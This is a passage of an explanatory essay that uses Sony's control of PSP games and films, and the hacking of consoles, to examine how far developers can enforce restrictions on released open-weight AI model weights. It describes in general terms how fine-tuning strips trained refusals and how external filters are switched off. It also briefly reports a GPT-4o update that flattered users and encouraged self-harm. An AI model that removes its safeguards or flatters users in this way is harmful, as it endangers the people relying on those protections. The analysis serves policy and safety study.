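# Can a developer control released AI model weights as Sony controlled PSP games?

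## What Sony could refuse on the PSP, and what a developer gives up by releasing weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run, copy and alter the model. Developers often release weights with conditions, such as a ban on using the model to make sexual images of real people. Whether such a condition has any effect once someone has downloaded the weights depends on who can enforce it.

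Sony faced a version of this problem with the PlayStation Portable (PSP), a handheld console released in Japan in December 2004 and in North America in March 2005. The PSP played games, films and music from an optical disc called the Universal Media Disc (UMD). Sony approved every game released on UMD, but films did not need its approval. This difference became public in the summer of 2005 and embarrassed the company. It is a rough guide to what an AI developer keeps and loses by publishing weights.

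### The adult discs of July 2005

In June 2005 two Tokyo companies announced pornographic films on UMD. One planned five titles for 8 July and the other three for 16 July, according to CDRinfo's news item *Sony's PlayStation Portable to Get First Pornos* (2005). Koichiro Katsurayama, a spokesman for Sony's games subsidiary, Sony Computer Entertainment, said it was "difficult for us to impose restrictions". He explained that Sony had shared the specifications for UMD and that discs made to them did not need its approval, whereas it licensed every PSP game. He also denied that Sony was counting on such titles to sell consoles, as adult tapes had helped to sell videocassette players.

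A Sony official also spoke to the Asahi Shimbun, the Japanese newspaper that broke the story. TechNewsWorld quoted the official as saying that the films were "utterly undesirable", "but we cannot stop software makers from selling such videos". Saying that Sony "cannot" stop the sales goes further than calling it "difficult", and that stronger claim needs testing.

Sony could refuse PSP games, and a surviving contract shows how. Sony Computer Entertainment America's *PSP Licensed Publisher Agreement* (2005) set the terms for Atari to publish PSP games in the United States and Canada. Before starting work on a game, Atari had to send Sony a written proposal, which Sony would mark "Pass", "Review" or "Fail". After a fail, neither Atari nor any other licensee could submit the idea again without substantial changes. Sony then reviewed the game at several stages of development, from the first playable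 version to the last, and could revoke its approval along the way. It also had to approve the finished software, the packaging and the advertisements. A plant designated by Sony pressed the discs only after these approvals. The contract's stated reasons for using a designated plant were compatibility, consistent quality and the need to build in "anti-piracy security systems". The contract also barred Atari from selling the game over a network, which would have bypassed the plant.

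The same contract defines a licensed product as a complete interactive game and expressly excludes "traditional non-interactive entertainment products such as movies or music", so an adult film never went through Sony's review. The contract covers only North America, and the Japanese discs would have come under other paperwork, but Katsurayama described the same division between games and films in Japan.

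Sony restricted PSP releases by type of disc, not by content, and Japanese publishers soon used this to sell adult games as films. UMD films could carry menus, and the menu scripting could run a simple story with pictures, text and choices. *What's the Deal with UMD-PG?*, by the blogger april ghost (2024), describes a small class of these games, sold in boxes marked UMD Video. One of them, *School Days*, filled four discs and could not save the player's progress, so each disc ended by displaying a password to type in on the next. A fan database lists 56 such editions. april ghost infers that publishers wanted to avoid the rating boards for games and that Sony did not want adult-rated games under its own name. This fits the PSP manual page *Parental control levels on games*, where Sony states that PlayStation "does not publish Adults Only games". Whatever the reasons, selling these works as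 films put them on the PSP when Sony would not have published them as games.

### How much truth there was in "cannot"

A Tech Monitor commentator writing in the same weeks was unsympathetic to Sony's dismay. Sony owned the UMD format, the commentator argued, and could have refused to license it to pornography companies if keeping pornography off the PSP had mattered enough. Those companies would have struggled without a licence, because UMD's copy protection combined 128-bit encryption with a unique identifier for each disc. Sony had not restricted licences in this way, because it wanted UMD to become a standard. Analysts estimated that it lost around 50 dollars on every console, and it hoped to earn the money back on games, films and music. Buyers would hesitate to build up a film collection on a disc that only one company supported, so Sony needed other companies to support it.

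Sony had planned to treat games and films differently, and said so before the scandal. In January 2005 Ken Kutaragi, the head of Sony Computer Entertainment, told journalists in Tokyo that the company would open the film and music versions of UMD to other manufacturers, who could then build players for them. He said the game version would stay "unique for PlayStation Portable", while film and music should be "a common application for everyone". CDRinfo's *Sony to open up PSP media format* (2005) reported these remarks about five months before the adult titles appeared.

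The plan also worked, at least at first. *Sony Reveals 17.2 Million UMDs Shipped* (Jenkins and Carless, 2005) reported that Sony had shipped 17.2 million UMDs by September 2005, of which about 8.2 million held films or music videos. Nearly half of the discs shipped were therefore a kind that Sony did not approve title by title.

Sony seems to have kept control over how UMD, the PSP's disc format, was used even after the format became a published standard. *Data Interchange on 60 mm Read-Only ODC* (2005), or ECMA-365, published by the Geneva standards body Ecma International, specifies the dimensions of the case, the optical properties of the disc, the spacing of the tracks and how a drive turns pits into bits. Anything beyond that, including the structure of the information on the disc, requires a separate agreement "between the interchange parties". The standard also notes that UMD remained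 a trade mark of Sony Computer Entertainment. A company working from ECMA-365 alone could have pressed a disc that a PSP was physically able to read, but it would not have learned from the standard how to make the console play a film.

The dates also suggest that film publishers relied on Sony's cooperation rather than on the published standard. Ecma's members adopted the standard in June 2005, the month the adult titles became news. Sony Computer Entertainment's *Highly Anticipated UMD Video Titles for PSP* (2005), a press release of 3 March, had already promised that films from various outside publishers would go on sale in Japan from April. Those publishers must have got their technical information from Sony, or with Sony's consent, before any standard existed. Sony also sold UMD Composer, a Sony Creative Software product that encoded a film, compiled its menus, generated the disc image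 and checked that the image complied with the format. The international version of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Data Interchange on 60 mm Read-Only ODC* (2006), came too late to matter here and has since lapsed.

The terms on which film publishers got access are unclear. "No approval" could mean that they signed nothing, or that they took out a general licence for the format and Sony then never looked at individual titles. A news report, copied into a video forum by a member called BJ_M, said UMD was like DVD in that any company could produce and distribute the discs. Tech Monitor, however, assumes a licence that Sony could withhold. None of these accounts shows whether film publishers paid a royalty or accepted any rule about content.

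They also don't name the plant that pressed the adult discs, which may be the more important gap. Shops sold no blank UMDs or machines for writing them, as april ghost notes, so a factory had to make the discs. If Sony owned or licensed that factory, it could have refused them there too. Access to production seems to have mattered to the same industry on Blu-ray, a later disc that Sony backed. Several adult studios told IT World Canada that they preferred the rival HD DVD because Blu-ray was hard to work with. A spokesman for one studio that planned to use both would not say how it would get the stampers, the moulds from which a plant presses discs. This suggests that control over factories can matter, but it doesn't prove anything about UMD.

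Sony may also have kept some say over films. In July 2005 it announced that it would "begin allowing" the rental of film UMDs in Japan, starting with a chain of fifty shops (Jenkins, 2005, *Sony To Allow UMD Rentals In Japan*). Sony would have needed some rights over the discs to allow this, but the announcement may have concerned only films that Sony itself had published.

Sony probably gave up its review of films when it set up the format, in exchange for the studios' support, and by June 2005 it likely could not take the review back easily. If it had suddenly demanded to approve every film, the demand would have applied to Paramount and Disney as well as to two small companies in Tokyo. Sony still made every PSP, and that summer it issued a software update to stop pirated games, which TechSpot's *PSP can play pirated games and more* mentions alongside the adult discs. In principle it might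 have used another update to reject particular films. But if nothing on the discs distinguished approved films from unapproved ones, Sony would have had to block each title after it went on sale. "Cannot" was a fair description of Sony's position in June, but Sony could have chosen to keep the review when it set up the format.

### What the console still enforced on films

Sony could not veto films, but its console kept applying rules to them. This is called platform control, where the device or service that runs a work enforces a restriction on it and blocks whatever violates it.

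One such rule was the parental lock, which Katsurayama offered as an answer to worried parents. Sony's *Parental Control Level*, another page of the manual, explains that an owner could switch the lock off or set it from 1 to 11, and that the default was 9. A disc could carry its own level, and the console would not play a disc whose level was higher than the owner's setting. Some discs had no level, and the PSP displayed a dash for them. The lock seems to have had little basis for blocking those discs, since there was no level to compare with the owner's setting. The protection thus depended on the publisher to label the film honestly, the parent to choose a setting, and the console to compare the two numbers.

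Region codes worked in a similar way. A publisher could mark a film for one part of the world, and a PSP from elsewhere would not play it. Katsurayama let the makers of the adult films decide whether their Japanese discs should play on consoles from abroad. The publisher set the restriction, and Sony supplied only the console that enforced it.

Other restrictions did not involve the console. Tech Monitor pointed out that in Britain every film on UMD would need a certificate from the British Board of Film Classification, so shops could sell an adult disc only to people over 18, as with a DVD. TechNewsWorld reported that in April 2005, before either Tokyo company had made its announcement, Playboy had begun offering video and pictures formatted for the PSP's screen. Because these files did not come on a disc, they needed no pressing plant, region code or certificate.

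### Hosted models, open weights and safeguards

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, often billions of them, until it gives useful output. The finished weights are data that a separate program loads and uses to turn a prompt into an answer. A developer can offer the model to the public in two ways.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but the weights stay on those computers. The provider can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run them on their own or rented machines, and the developer has none of those powers.

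Users of open weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes so that it handles abbreviations better. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. Changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove a safeguard or add a harmful ability is usually called tampering. A model made by modifying another model's weights is called a derivative model.

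A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful uses. Some safeguards sit around the model, such as a filter that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. Others are in the weights: the developer may train the model to refuse, or may keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, anyone who runs a released model can easily switch off an external filter. Safeguards in the weights take more work to remove, but in the survey's judgement enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model. Developers can realistically aim only to make removal burdensome. People have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

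A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can use the code to check that the key holder approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. A console maker can write the machine's software so that it performs this check and blocks any game without a valid signature. A model developer can sign weights too, which lets a careful user confirm that a download is genuine. But signing the weights doesn't prevent altered copies from running on an ordinary computer, because the owner chooses the software and can use a program that loads weights without checking signatures.

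### A model that OpenAI could withdraw and one that it could not

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of release with two models from the same company. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted and offered through ChatGPT. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could do without users' cooperation because everyone reached the model through OpenAI's computers.

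OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing models. Casper and colleagues observe that this release was not reversible. They do not report that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's, but if one had come to light, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, removed the old one from its own page and warned people about it. Those steps might have helped a good deal, because a model that is hard to find gets less use. But nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using the copies they already have.

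Besides losing the ability to recall a model, a developer that publishes weights cannot see what most people do with them, so it may never learn that something needs correcting. It also cannot turn away one customer while serving the rest. Once copies and derivatives have changed hands a few times across borders, it is hard to say who is responsible for what a model does.

In return for giving up control, the developer gets wide distribution. Other people build on open weights, and power over the technology ends up in more hands. Outsiders can also study these models in ways that a hosted service does not permit. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China that was close to the best of its time. A developer can delay the irreversible step through what the survey calls staged deployment, in which it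 first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only when it is satisfied. As with Sony's choice about films, the developer has this power only before release.

### How far the comparison goes

A PSP game resembles a hosted model because someone can refuse to let either reach the public. No one has that power over a UMD film, which in this respect resembles an open-weight model.

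| | PSP game | Hosted model | UMD film | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | Sony, before the plant presses the disc | The provider, at every request | The film's publisher | Whoever holds a copy |
| What runs it | A PSP | The provider's computers | A PSP | Any suitable hardware |
| What recall can reach | Discs still in the shops | Every user | Discs still in the shops | Downloads that have not happened yet |

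Sony's control over PSP games resembles a provider's control over a hosted model only loosely. Sony had the most power over a game before it was sold. Its contract obliged a publisher to fix serious defects and, if Sony thought it necessary, to recall the game, but Sony could not reach the discs people already had at home. A provider keeps its power over a hosted model for as long as the service runs, so in that respect it controls the model more tightly than Sony controlled any PSP game.

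The second pairing fails in the opposite direction, because an adult UMD still needed a Sony player. Kutaragi had invited other companies to build players, but none did, so the PSP remained the only machine that could play the disc. The parental lock and region code therefore worked even on films whose makers had no obligations to Sony. Open weights, by contrast, run on hardware from many manufacturers, under software that the user can replace, unless the developer encrypts them for approved machines, which would then serve a similar role to the PSP.

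A UMD was also a read-only disc, so a buyer who disliked the film could not re-edit it and press a new edition. A user of open weights can do nearly that, and can put the result online the same day. A developer that publishes weights therefore keeps less control than Sony had in June 2005, when Sony lacked one veto but still controlled the console. The developer is closer to a film studio that has handed out its master tapes for people to play on their own machines.

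Sony's case shows that "control" is too coarse a word, because it covers restrictions that can hold or fail independently. The ban on adult games depended on Sony's review and on the plants that pressed the discs. The region code depended on the console, and the age limit in Britain depended on shopkeepers and the law. The restrictions that developers place on models, such as a trained refusal, a clause in a licence or a rule on a download site, differ in the same way. Each raises the question that Sony's spokesman faced over the films, of who or what enforces the restriction once a copy exists.

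## How well console and disc controls held

Sony enforced its approval of PSP games through contracts with publishers and through the console itself, which refused to run programs that Sony had not signed. Hackers got past the console's checks within about two months and have gone on to attack later consoles. Companies therefore have some twenty years' experience of selling machines that restrict what their buyers can do. The evidence from that experience comes from case reports rather than an experiment, because nobody sold the same console with and without a lock, and hackers chose their own targets.

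### How the PSP kept out unapproved games

Atari's contract with Sony Computer Entertainment America gave Sony approval of each game and required the discs to be made at a plant Sony chose. Other clauses closed off ways around that approval. Atari promised not to decrypt or decompile the software Sony supplied, or use it to develop an emulator, a program that lets another machine run PSP games. Atari kept the rights to its own code and could reuse it on rival consoles. But the plant made the production master for the PSP discs, and the contract forbade both Sony and the plant to release it to Atari. Sony also approved each pressing order. The invoice combined the manufacturing price with Sony's royalty, so Atari owed Sony money for every copy made, whether or not it sold.

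Copetti (2021), in *PlayStation Portable (PSP) Architecture*, explains that Sony encrypted the contents of game discs and that the chip controlling the drive decrypted them only after authenticating the disc. Sony also encrypted and signed programs with keys it kept secret.

A signature check is only as reliable as the software that performs it, so the PSP also had to check its own system software, using a process called a chain of trust. When the owner switched the console on, the processor ran a small program permanently written into the chip at the factory. This program decrypted and checked the next piece of software, which loaded the piece after that, and so on up to the menu. Sony could replace all the later pieces through firmware updates, which are new versions of a device's built-in software. Neither hackers nor Sony could change the first program, so any mistake in it would remain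 in every PSP already sold.

### How hackers got past the PSP's locks

The firmware on the first Japanese PSPs ran unsigned programs from a memory stick, so users didn't have to bypass any signature checks. Copetti thinks this was probably an accident, because manufacturers commonly leave these checks out of the machines they give to game developers, and Sony may have forgotten to turn them back on.

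Yifan Lu, who hacked the PSP's successor, the PS Vita, wrote on the blog yifan.lu in 2015 that the PSP's first firmware also left its system files unencrypted. Hackers studied the files before Sony issued a corrected version. They used what they had learned to break version 1.50, then used 1.50 to break 2.00, and so on. Sony seems to have learned from this. In June 2015, more than three years after the Vita went on sale, Lu knew of only one way to run unapproved programs directly on its processor.

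Sony issued six PSP updates in 2006 and six more in 2007. In August 2007 hackers released a method that took control of the console during the first step of start-up, which is run by a permanent program, so Sony could fix the flaw only in newly made consoles. That December TyRaNiD (2007), a hacker who had taken part in the work, described it in *Playstation Portable Cracking*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress hacker conference in Berlin, and said that "Sony had lost from day one".

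Sony had more success with later PSP models. Davee (2017), in *6.61 Infinity*, a PSP hacker's account of the whole period, explains that these came with corrected start-up code. For some time their owners could use only temporary modifications, which they had to reload after every restart.

Then hackers broke the PlayStation 3 (PS3), which contained keys for PSP software because Sony had built a PSP emulator into it. Once those keys were public, outsiders could sign ordinary PSP programs that the PSP would accept as genuine. This apparently worked because part of the PSP's checking relied on shared secret keys, which can approve programs as well as check them and must be stored in any machine that does the checking. A true digital signature avoids this weakness, because the checking machine needs only the public key. Sony's later firmware required such a signature on the files used at start-up,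 and Davee acknowledges that outsiders could not forge it.

Davee's own permanent modification got around that requirement in 2017 on most models, but not on the last one, the PSP Street. Nobody had managed to read the permanent start-up program in the newer models either. Davee expected that nobody ever would, because people had lost interest in the PSP, so the survival of these protections doesn't show that they were unbreakable.

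### How long other consoles lasted

At the same Berlin conference in 2007, Michael Steil, who had worked on running Linux on Microsoft's Xbox, compared how long various devices had lasted before someone first broke their security. He updated the comparison in 2010. These are his figures for games consoles, except the PlayStation 2, for which he gave no time.

| Console | Year | Main protections he listed | Time to first break |
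|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months |
| PSP | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | As the Xbox, plus encrypted memory and a supervising layer of software | 12 months |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month |
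| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, a supervising layer, an isolated processor | 4 years |

Steil concluded that better-protected consoles generally took longer to hack, but that hackers' motives also mattered. The GameCube had weak security but still lasted a year, which he attributed to hackers being busy with the Xbox. He thought most hackers wanted to run their own software and that piracy followed as a side effect. The PS3 lasted longest, and Sony had initially let its owners install Linux. Sony left that option out of a new model in September 2009 and removed it from older ones through an update in April 2010. That August, a company announced a device for breaking the PS3's security.

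The comparison is weak evidence. Steil's "hacked" covers events as different as running a small program through a bug and taking control of the whole machine. He left out a 2006 modification of the Xbox 360's disc drive that let people play copied games, because it did not let them run their own programs. Several people who replied to him, one of whom claimed to have written such a hack, insisted that piracy had been the aim. With so few devices, and a different number of people working on each, nobody can separate the strength of a device's protection from the effort spent breaking it. His figures also show only when the first expert succeeded, not when ordinary owners could do the same.

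Steil claimed that every popular locked system eventually gets hacked. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, nobody broke its permanent start-up code until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen did so about twelve years later. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that the break gives complete control of the console and that Gaasedelen says Microsoft cannot patch it. Steil was right in the end, but the delay covered the console's whole commercial life. Microsoft had also let owners run their own software in a separate developer mode since 2016, which fits Steil's explanation of the PS3.

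Gaasedelen's attack is also very hard to repeat. It needs custom equipment attached to the console, works on early models, and succeeds about once in ten thousand tries even after millions of attempts at tuning. By contrast, TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that Relapse, a PlayStation 5 (PS5) break that hackers released in September 2026, can unlock a console in less than a minute. A lock still restrains nearly everyone if an expert must defeat it afresh on every machine, but it restrains few people who want to get past it once they can download an expert's break. Altered model weights are closer to Relapse, since anyone who downloads them gets the finished result without needing to know how to make it.

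### How Sony regained ground

Sony's experience with the PS3 shows how much control a company can recover after seeming to lose it completely. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow announced that it could work out the secret key Sony used to sign PS3 software. *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (Schneier on Security, 2011) noted that Sony had mistakenly used poor random numbers when signing. The group kept the key to itself, but George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, published a PS3 signing key on 3 January 2011. A PS3 could not distinguish a program a stranger signed with that key from one signed by Sony, and no update could change the part of the start-up software that relied on the key.

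Sony released firmware 3.56, which hackers got past within a day, and then 3.60, which held up much better. According to the wiki article *PlayStation 3 homebrew*, Sony also blocked consoles with older firmware from the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and changed the start-up software in newly made machines. These measures had a partial but lasting effect. In October 2024, owners could still install permanently modified firmware on any PS3 that had left the factory with version 3.56 or earlier. Owners of later machines had to wait until 2019 for a modification that worked on every model, and they had to reload it after each restart.

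Each of these measures worked only on people who wanted something more from Sony. An update couldn't secure a console unless the owner installed it, so Sony gave owners reasons to do so. On the PSP, it bundled security fixes with features such as a web browser, and new games required recent firmware. New hardware restrained only the people who bought it, and the network ban mattered only to those who wanted to go online. Someone with an old PSP and a collection of copied games could ignore all of this indefinitely. Hackers also got around the firmware requirement on the PS3 by altering new games to run on old firmware. The network ban was harder to evade because Sony's own servers did the checking, which made it more like the controls on a hosted AI model than a lock inside a console.

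Sony and hackers are in the same contest over the PS5. Relapse worked on nearly every firmware version except the newest, 14.00, and TechSpot reported that most consoles in shops still had a vulnerable version. In October, after reports that hackers had cracked version 14.10, Sony replaced it with 14.20. Harper (2026) reported in *Sony Patches PS5 Again* that hackers had partly broken 14.20 within hours. Further updates followed on 2 and 18 November and on 3 December. According to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026), Sony told owners that they needed the 18 November update to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which came out immediately afterwards and gave them an unusually strong reason to update. A hacker known as Jordy advised anyone who wanted an unlocked console to stop at the November version.

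Sony had earlier paid Jordy 50,000 dollars for reporting a flaw. Such payments give a company another way to regain control, because they leave hackers with fewer flaws to use. They may also divide hackers. In September a well-known PlayStation hacker announced that he was quitting after a quarrel involving the reporting of an important flaw to Sony and other people's use of AI to write code. Zwiezen (2026), in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6*, warned that a planned version of Linux for newer PS5s might never appear as a result.

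Payments and updates cannot change what is built into a chip at the factory. In the last hours of 2025, hackers began discussing what they said were the PS5's permanent start-up keys. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explained that Sony could replace those keys only in chips it had not yet made.

A developer of open weights has much less to withhold, because a downloaded model works without updates or an account. The developer can publish a better model, and many users will probably move to it, but the old copy keeps all its abilities.

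### Hobbyists who modified consoles and publishers who sold games

A modified console lets its owner run unapproved software, but this is of little use to a company that wants to sell a game to millions of people, most of whom have never modified a console. Sony could therefore keep control over publishers even after losing it over hobbyists.

Publishers' contracts suggest that Sony kept its control over them even after its consoles were hacked. An American stock-market filing of 2008, made after hackers had defeated the PSP's start-up code, includes a PSP agreement between Sony Computer Entertainment America and a small publisher, Destination Software. The agreement has the same chapters on quality standards, manufacture and royalties as Atari's, although the companies may have signed it some time before the filing. A Sony Computer Entertainment contract filed in 2009 still let Sony choose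 the pressing plants "in its sole discretion". In 2017, six years after Hotz published the PS3 key, another company filed Sony Computer Entertainment's *PlayStation Global Developer & Publisher Agreement*, which has sections headed "Conditional License Grant" and "Compliance with Guidelines". Microsoft's *Xbox 360 Publisher License Agreement* has similar controls, making certification by Microsoft the last step before anyone manufactures or distributes a game.

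Publishers had the means to work without Sony, because volunteers had published a free PSP development kit that reproduced many of the official functions. Copetti mentions businesses that sold modification chips for the console, but mentions no company that sold unlicensed PSP games through ordinary shops.

This evidence is indirect. Publishers may have signed because they wanted Sony's tools, trademarks and marketing, and might have signed even if the PSP had never had a lock. We also can't tell from filed contracts how many games other companies sold without a contract. A count of unlicensed commercial releases before and after each break would be better evidence. Still, the simplest reading is that control over publishers lasted longer than control over determined owners, because publishers needed a pressing plant, shops and games that ran on unmodified consoles, and had businesses that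 Sony could sue.

A company that builds a product on open weights can also be sued, but it doesn't need the developer's permission to reach its customers. It can run the model on its own computers and sell access to the results.

### What the law allowed

An American appeals court had already limited how far a console maker could use copyright to keep out unlicensed publishers in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade, a games company, wanted to sell cartridges for Sega's Genesis console without accepting Sega's licence. It bought Sega games, converted their code back into readable form to learn what the console required, and wrote its own games to meet those requirements. Accolade also included a short piece of code that newer Genesis consoles checked for before running a cartridge. The Ninth Circuit held that copying code to study it was fair use where there was no other way to learn the functional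 requirements and the company had a legitimate reason for wanting them. Sega could still design a lock, but copyright did not entitle it to stop a competitor from learning how to satisfy it.

The same court extended this reasoning in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix sold an emulator that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh. Connectix's engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while working out how it behaved, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court called the copying fair use and lifted an order that had stopped sales. It accepted that Sony might lose some console sales and treated that as legitimate competition.

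Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, protects the locks themselves. It forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools designed mainly for that purpose. The law still allows a narrower version of Accolade's project. Someone who lawfully has a program may circumvent its lock to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it, if that information is not readily available and the work breaks no other copyright rule. The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions, and in 2012 allowed owners to unlock smartphones to run other software but refused the same permission for games consoles.

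In January 2011, Sony sued Hotz and fail0verflow under section 1201 and a law against computer intrusion. Hotz settled at the end of March and accepted a permanent court order that barred him from reverse-engineering the console again, but the key was already public. Because the case settled, no court decided whether publishing the key had been illegal.

Legal threats have worked faster and better against services that one operator can shut down than against software that many people have already copied. In October 2026 a PS5 tool called Overdrive offered full games for free through an imitation of Sony's online store. Harper reports that it disappeared within 24 hours, after a demand to stop, though he thinks similar tools may follow.

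Section 1201 offers little obvious help to a developer that publishes its weights in the ordinary way, because anyone can download and open the file without getting past a lock. To forbid particular uses, the developer has to rely mainly on its licence, and whether that licence is enforceable is a separate legal question.

### Blu-ray and the pressing plants

Blu-ray showed that a company could partly control a disc through the factories that made it, a question Sony's films on UMD had raised. IT World Canada reported in early 2007 that Sony would not let its disc-making subsidiary, Sony DADC, press adult films, but would not try to keep them off the format completely. Adult film studios therefore had to find another plant.

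Some studios believed the refusal went further. Robby D, a director at Digital Playground, understood that Sony had threatened to take away the licence of any plant that pressed adult discs. That was hearsay, and the Blu-ray Disc Association, which oversaw licensing of the format, replied that it had banned nobody. Jackie Ramos of Wicked Pictures said nobody refused outright, "But Blu-ray just offers no help". These accounts could all be true. If Sony's plants refused and other plants were nervous about offending Sony, a studio would have had trouble even though no rule forbade its film.

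The trouble does not seem to have lasted long in Japan. By the middle of 2007, a Japanese disc company had arranged for a plant in Taiwan to press adult films and was importing the discs, according to Infopackets' *Sony No longer PG-13?*, which relied on other news reports. A director at the Japanese company said that domestic plants could not accept adult contracts. The Taiwanese plant had obtained its pressing machine from Sony and expected to begin mass production in August. Infopackets explained the apparent contradiction by saying that Sony's policy applied only in the United States, but IT World Canada had described a policy for every market where Sony operated. Perhaps Sony distinguished between pressing adult discs itself and selling equipment to a plant that would press them.

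Either way, the plants' refusal caused a delay and a detour through another country, but only because very few factories could make the discs. Copying a model's weights doesn't require a factory, so a developer can't hinder it in the same way.

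## Can a copied file enforce its own restrictions? The theory

The PSP could block an unsigned game because Sony had designed the machine that did the checking. Open weights usually run on a machine the developer doesn't control, under software the user chooses. If the developer adds a rule that the model must stop working after a certain date, the user's machine has to carry out that rule, and the user can switch to a program that skips it. A trained refusal is harder to remove because no single line of code contains it, but the user can still read and change any weight.

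For a restriction to hold, it therefore seems that either some of the computation must happen on a machine the user doesn't control, or the file must lack the ability the developer wants to withhold. The machine could be a provider's server or a chip that decrypts the weights only inside a protected area (confidential computing). Computer scientists have tried to avoid this choice by making programs impossible to understand or copy. They have also studied how useful a restriction is if only a few people can break it.

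### One unprotected copy

The best-known argument that a few people are enough comes from Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. The four authors were engineers at Microsoft, writing about songs, films and software. By "darknet" they meant all the ways people share copies without permission, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

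1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If all three hold, most people never have to break the lock themselves, because they can download a copy that someone else has unlocked. The argument covers only works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and the engineers expressly excluded military and industrial secrets. It therefore doesn't cover a developer that gives its weights to five vetted laboratories.

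The argument also depends on how well the sharing network works. People need to be able to add works to it, transmit them, store them, play them on their devices and search for them. Search was the weak point of Napster, a music-sharing service from 1999. Its users kept the songs on their own computers, but Napster ran the central index, and a court ordered it to block certain searches. Users left as the list of available songs shrank. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index. But most of its users downloaded without sharing, so a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files, which gave lawyers a short list of targets. Biddle and colleagues expected that if the courts closed the global networks, people would go back to sharing among friends, and popular works would spread quickly from one group to the next.

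Open weights depend much less on a darknet because the developer publishes an unlocked copy, ordinary computers can run it, and legitimate websites host and list both the original and many altered versions. A site that removed altered models from its search results would be doing roughly what the court made Napster do.

### A hundred thousand downloaders

Suppose 100,000 people download a model, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stripping out a safeguard and republishing the result. The chance that they all fail is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995%. Once one person succeeds, everyone else can download the stripped model.

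Now suppose nobody can share a successful break, so each user must break their own device. With the same odds, about ten people succeed and the safeguard holds for the other 99,990. Making the safeguard ten times harder to break would cut the ten successes to about one. If people can republish, the same improvement only lowers the chance of a leak from 99.995% to about 63%. To lower that chance to 5%, the developer would have to reduce each person's chance of success to about 1 in 2 million.

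Biddle and colleagues distinguished locks that one break opens everywhere from locks that must be broken separately on each device. Consoles fall between the two. Relapse, the downloadable PS5 break, is close to the first kind, and the Xbox One break is closer to the second. Even with Relapse, each owner has to run the break on their own console, and a copied game is useless to anyone who hasn't. A model stripped of its restrictions, by contrast, needs only a computer powerful enough to run it.

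The chance of a leak depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Differences in skill alone do not reduce it. If ten experts are certain to succeed and everyone else is certain to fail, the average chance of success is still 1 in 10,000, but a leak is certain. An obstacle shared by all downloaders does reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no available method defeats the safeguard, and a 10% chance that one does, in which case each downloader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it work. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a leak is only about 10%, because all 100,000 attempts depend on whether a working method exists. This protection may not last, since someone can invent a new method next year and use it on a file they downloaded today.

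A developer might also give each user a different version of the model, so that breaking one copy doesn't help someone break another. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) proposes this for models built into devices, where an attacker who has the original weights can use them to attack other devices. The method changes the weights and also adds, splits and merges layers, because if only the weights differed, an attacker could compare several copies statistically and reconstruct the original. Biddle and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in songs with hidden marks identifying the buyer, where a few buyers could average their copies to damage the marks. Varying the copies may protect other people's devices, but it doesn't stop someone from republishing the one copy they have opened.

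### Making a program impossible to understand

The basic argument assumes that a user who can see the weights can also change them usefully, which might not be true if the file were unintelligible enough. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites another program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand it. Ideally the result is a "virtual black box", from which people can learn only what they could learn by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. A model in this form would be as opaque on the user's computer as it is on a provider's server.

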